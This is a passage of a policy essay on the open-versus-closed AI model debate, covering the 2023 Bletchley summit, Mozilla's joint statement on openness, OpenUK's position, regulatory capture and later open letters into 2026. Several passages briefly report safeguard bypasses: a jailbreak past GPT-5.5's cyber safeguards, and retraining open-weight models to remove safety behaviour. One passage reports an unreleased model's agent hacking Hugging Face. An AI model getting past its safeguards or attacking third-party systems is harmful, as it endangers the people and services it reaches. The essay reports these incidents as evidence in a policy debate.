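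These are good reasons to open a testing tool, but they have little bearing on whether to open a model. Brock recognised this, writing that the release was "not in any way about AI being 'open sourced'". Inspect is ordinary software, so programmers can read it and fix its faults, and it does not give its users a powerful model they didn't have before. Yi's roundtable had made a similar distinction six months earlier, when it welcomed the sharing of evaluation tools but warned that this did not make anyone "risk-free".

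Inspect has also been useful for closed models. By OpenUK's account, the Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, has used it to audit frontier models independently. In early 2026 its testers found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could autonomously carry out a complex simulated attack on a corporate network. They also found a jailbreak that got past all the cyber safeguards on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, before the model's public release. In the same OpenUK report, James Drayson, chief executive of the British company Locai Labs, argued that closed systems are unaudited while communities audit open ones. The Institute's work shows that some closed systems are audited too, although their developers still have more control over who can examine them.

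### The risks of open-weight models in 2026

Open models were well behind the best closed ones in 2023, which limited the harm they could do. The gap has since narrowed considerably. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the European think tank CFG, cited a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the gap at less than a year. By July 2026, according to OpenUK, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 had come fourth in an intelligence ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

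*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is part of a series of expert reports that the governments at Bletchley asked for. It drew on more than 100 experts and found that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, as described in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. This is the best evidence against OpenUK's claim that the risks are largely the same.

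Closed models are not secure either. The 2025 update reported that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. But as CFG noted, people can also retrain an open-weight model to bypass its safeguards.

This can happen by accident. When Locai Labs retrained a Qwen model on Welsh, its Welsh improved but its results on mathematics, science and safety tests got worse by around 50%, Drayson told OpenUK. The company then developed a method that mixes the new training material with data the model generated itself, and says this preserves the earlier standards. Locai could do this work only because the weights were open, but a less careful company might not have checked the safety results.

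Defenders also need access to AI models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on one of its unreleased models had hacked Hugging Face. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said that defenders were struggling to respond because they had no access to the model, and that open models were becoming more secure than closed ones. The lack of access is a real drawback of secrecy. Wolf's claim about open models is an opinion, and OpenUK's own review of recent research included Mozilla's finding that security depends less on a system's licence than on how people build and run it.

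The same OpenUK report takes a more cautious view of openness than anything Brock said in 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI had restricted access to their most capable tools for finding security flaws, and other companies were supplying fixes to paying customers first. Karan Saini, OpenUK's research manager, said these companies believed that publication currently "arms attackers faster than it protects defenders", and called this "not obviously wrong". AI was also finding flaws faster than people could deal with them. GitHub was making more than 6,000 decisions a month on security advisories and still could not keep up, so "many eyes" were no longer enough without more people to fix the flaws.

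Saini objected that organisations able to pay would get protection first for software that everyone relies on. Saini wanted to judge the arrangement by how long fixes took to reach the public version and what share of the flaws ever got fixed there. None of the companies published either figure.

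## Mozilla's joint statement on AI safety and openness

On 31 October 2023, the day before the summit opened, Mozilla published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, an open letter arguing that openness would help keep people safe from AI. The letter made much the same case as Brock but had many more signatories, including people from several open source bodies that were not on the summit's guest list. The signatories did not define "open" or ask any government for a particular rule.

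Mark Surman, head of the Mozilla Foundation, and a co-author explained the letter's purpose a week later in Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023). They thought the week's publicity had reduced AI policy to a choice between "unbridled optimism" and "existential fear". Their third way combined well-designed regulation, open markets and open source. They disliked the summit's focus on companies regulating themselves and the hints that developers might need a government licence for large language models.

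They were also thinking about US and EU policy. On 30 October, President Biden had told the US Commerce Department to collect views on the risks and benefits of powerful models with widely available weights, and the EU was still working on its AI Act. Surman and his co-author wanted careful study of this kind instead of a rush to shut open models down, and wrote that this was "exactly the goal" of the letter.

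### What the signatories claimed

The signatories accepted that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly, but said the same is true of proprietary technology. This is right, but it doesn't show that the risks are equally large, and nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Surman and his co-author went further in their post and wrote that proprietary technologies are "just as likely to be abused". They appealed to the history of the internet but gave no figures. OpenUK's claim that the risks are "largely the same" has the same weakness.

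The signatories also claimed that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They gave no example, although the later post mentioned critical bugs that open source had helped catch in AI development software. Catching those bugs shows that scrutiny can make ordinary software safer, but not that it does the same for a model's weights.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), from a hearing on 8 November, also contains a counterexample. Adriano Koshiyama, co-chief executive of Holistic AI, described facial recognition models that anyone can download from GitHub. He said academics had found plenty of evidence that these models were biased by race, gender and age, but nobody had fixed them and people were still using them in real products. Researchers had found the faults, but their scrutiny made nobody safer because no one was responsible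 for acting on it.

The *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI*, a separate letter that the Mozilla Foundation helped organise, distinguished between helping developers and users make their AI products safe and stopping malicious people from misusing AI. Its 30 signatories thought open source was generally good for product safety but acknowledged a "vigorous debate" about misuse. The joint statement used "safer" to cover both, and its claim about scrutiny is much easier to defend for product safety.

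The signatories called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight, proprietary control of the most important models can protect society. Few people at Bletchley seem to have held that view. According to the UK government's notes, even the roundtable most worried about open access models wanted an open discussion to balance their risks and benefits. The signatories did not address the more moderate view that a few very capable models should be kept closed, though secrecy is not the only protection.

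The signatories then warned that rushing into "the wrong kind of regulation" can concentrate power and so hurt competition and innovation. They said history shows this, but again gave no example. Moez Draief, a signatory and the managing director of Mozilla's AI company, Mozilla.ai, told the Lords that this could happen if testing before release became very onerous, because only the few companies that could afford the tests would be able to release models.

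Finally, the signatories asked for investment in a range of approaches, "from open source to open science", for three purposes:

1. Independent research and shared knowledge, so that people understand AI's capabilities and harms sooner.
2. Public accountability, by helping regulators adopt tools for monitoring large AI systems.
3. Easier entry for new developers who want to build AI responsibly.

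Regulators could also monitor closed models if the law gave them access, so public accountability does not by itself require developers to release weights. New developers have more to gain than regulators from a release, since few can afford to train a large model from scratch.

### What they left out

The signatories acknowledged that they had "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released". They did not name a law, say what tests a model should pass before release, or say how dangerous a model would have to be for its developer to hold it back.

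These differences were large. Amba Kak, the executive director of the AI Now Institute, signed the statement and attended both days of the summit. In her speech on the second day, published as *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (Kak, 2023), she told government leaders and company executives that a handful of firms had too much power over AI and that this was creating "single points of failure". Brock told her audience in London something similar the same day. But Kak also said that AI systems "must not be released widely" until they have been shown to deal adequately with their risks, and that she wanted enforceable consequences for any harms that testers find. Her condition would apply to open models as well as closed ones, and could stop some releases. A letter that included it would probably have lost some of the other signatories.

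### Who signed

Mozilla's page shows 82 names in full. They include people who build open models, people who campaign against the harms of AI, and two serving ministers:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Companies and groups that build or share open models | Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau (Meta), Arthur Mensch (Mistral), Julien Chaumond (Hugging Face), Stella Biderman (EleutherAI) |
| Open source and open knowledge bodies | Stefano Maffulli (Open Source Initiative), Brian Behlendorf (Linux Foundation), Catherine Stihler (Creative Commons), Jimmy Wales (Wikimedia Foundation) |
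| Campaign and policy groups | Amba Kak (AI Now Institute), Joy Buolamwini (Algorithmic Justice League), Corynne McSherry (Electronic Frontier Foundation) |
| Academics | Arvind Narayanan (Princeton), Deborah Raji (UC Berkeley), Marietje Schaake (Stanford) |
| Ministers | Jean-Noël Barrot (France), Audrey Tang (Taiwan) |

Wodecki put the number of signatures at about 150 on 2 November, two days after the statement's release. The total had passed 1,500 by 7 November, according to Surman and his co-author, and Mozilla's page now gives 1,821.

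Some of the 82 signatories had a commercial interest. Seven worked for Meta, Mistral or Hugging Face, and at least nine had a connection to Mozilla, counting Draief and one Mozilla fellow. Baroness Harding, a member of the Lords committee, asked witnesses whether the arguments for open and closed models were both "entirely self-serving". Support for this statement was not entirely self-serving, because groups such as the Algorithmic Justice League and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had no models to sell. Their support is better evidence of a real worry about concentrated power than Meta's is, though it is weak evidence on whether open models are safe.

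At least 14 organisations on the UK government's attendee list had someone among the statement's 82 signatories. The list names only organisations, so it doesn't show how many signatories went to Bletchley. Kak and Schaake did attend, and Schaake chaired a roundtable. Barrot's signature is consistent with OpenUK's later account that the French delegation spoke up for open source, but doesn't confirm it.

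Maffulli, Behlendorf and Stihler are more relevant to OpenUK's complaint, because the statement gave people from uninvited bodies a public say in the same week. The news site NEN reported that Mozilla also backed the unions' letter to Sunak.

### OpenUK's connection to the statement

Neither Brock nor OpenUK is among the 82 names. Brock could be one of the other 1,739 signatories, but no signature or public endorsement from her or OpenUK is known. The two campaigns ran in parallel, with no documented formal link.

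OpenUK almost certainly knew about the statement, because its list of press coverage for that week includes Wodecki's article, which described it. The list has no entry for the statement itself. Wodecki quoted Brock praising Dowden's remarks on open source, but the quote comes just after a mention of the signatories, so a quick reader might mistake her for one of them. On the day Mozilla published the statement, OpenUK was publicising its own poll of business professionals, which Angert announced.

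*Give AI systems safe access to public data, government urged* (Hornstein, 2023) reported on 13 November that OpenUK had signed a joint letter with the IP Federation, Wikimedia UK, the Entrepreneurs Network and others. The signatories wanted the government to clarify that developers could train AI on data that is lawfully available to the public, and argued that this access was vital to the safety goals of the Bletchley Declaration. Their request was much narrower than Mozilla's, since it focused on a specific area of British law and included a proposed code of practice. But its link to safety was weaker, because more training data can make a model more capable without making it safer.

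OpenUK and the signatories of Mozilla's statement both valued transparency, feared that a few companies would control AI, and thought badly designed rules could make this worse. But they disagreed about whether to settle the meaning of "open" first. Mozilla's signatories wrote that the continuing debate over the word "should not slow us down". OpenUK told the Lords that the first risk from the spread of open-source models was that people would misunderstand the term and treat all degrees of openness alike.

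Mozilla gave OpenUK some reason to worry. A post by Surman and a co-author described models with widely available weights as "in essence, open-source foundation models". That description would include Llama 2, which OpenUK refused to call open source. When a peer asked Draief how open a model had to be to qualify, he said it depended on the context and declined to give a minimum. He also said that developers could "open" source code and training data without making them available, for example by letting outsiders examine them through an online interface, which falls far short of what an open source licence allows.

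OpenUK has kept to its standard for open source. Its July 2026 report, *Open Source Tools for AI* (Foxwell, 2026), says that true open source is "free from restrictions on users and use". But Maffulli, whose organisation maintains the Open Source Definition, was willing to sign a statement that left "open" undefined. A loose term is useful for gathering signatures, of which the statement had 1,821, but legislators need a more precise one.

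### Is every safety rule regulatory capture?

As the summit ended, the technology newsletter Platformer disputed the argument that rules for AI would benefit only the biggest companies. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* argued that not every safety rule is regulatory capture. It pointed out that even challengers to the big companies were asking governments to step in, so the rules couldn't simply be a trick by the market leaders.

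Platformer summed up the critics' case with a comparison that it admitted was too glib. Suppose the hammer has just been invented and people worry about hammer attacks. The government could require every buyer to get a licence, or it could prosecute assaults and let anyone buy a hammer. The second approach works well because most people use hammers to build things and the police can deal with the rest. It works less well for a technology that might let one person harm thousands, since prosecution happens only after the harm is done.

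A rule that helps large companies can still be necessary. Drug trials are expensive and favour big manufacturers, but few people would abolish them for that reason. Anyone who calls a safety rule regulatory capture needs to show that the rule does little to improve safety, or that a cheaper one would work as well.

The signatories warned about the wrong kind of regulation, but never said every safety rule was regulatory capture. Surman and his co-author put well-designed regulation first among their three levers. They wanted to hold companies accountable for harm, and supported a British bill to restrain dominant technology firms before those firms could shut out competitors. Mozilla wrote on its blog that "binding rules" should be part of protecting people. Meta and Mistral, which both had employees among the signatories, joined the UK government's plan for safety testing the same week.

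People could agree with the letter and still want much stricter regulation. In a commentary for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, Georg Riekeles and Max von Thun quoted it to argue for audits, the break-up of anti-competitive deals and a legal duty on dominant AI companies to act in the public interest. They described the signatories as 1,500 "civil society actors", although Meta employees and an investor from Andreessen Horowitz also signed.

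This reply answers the charge of opposing all rules, but the signatories gave no way to tell the wrong kind of regulation from the right kind. A company could therefore cite the statement against almost any rule it disliked. Draief's point about cost is a better guide. John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at the University of York, told the same hearing that independent testing could encourage competition if the results were published on a scale people understood, as with crash-test ratings for cars. He and Draief can both be right if a public body such as the UK's AI Safety Institute runs and pays for the tests, because a small developer could then pass them without a large budget.

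### Later letters

Mozilla's next letter, written in March 2024 with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US campaign group, was about the Commerce Department's consultation on open models. Mozilla (2024) reported that the letter urged the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" over whether and how to regulate the publication of such models. Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* (2024) described a meeting that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco that November to draw up a research agenda on openness and safety. The meeting was an official event in the run-up to the Paris summit.

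The statement ended by calling openness "an antidote, not a poison". Surman returned to the image in Fortune (2026), but this time the problem he described was mainly the dominance of closed models and of laboratories in Silicon Valley and China. He proposed that a coalition of "middle powers" such as Canada and the EU build their own open source AI.

In July 2026, after the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, Microsoft led a letter in defence of open-weight models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies and organisations as signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon, the Linux Foundation and, later, OpenAI. They repeated the 2023 argument that closed models are not safe just because they are closed, and added the argument about single points of failure. They avoided the dispute over "open source" by writing about open weights. Anthropic did not sign.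 Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later that people could misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but insisted that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models.
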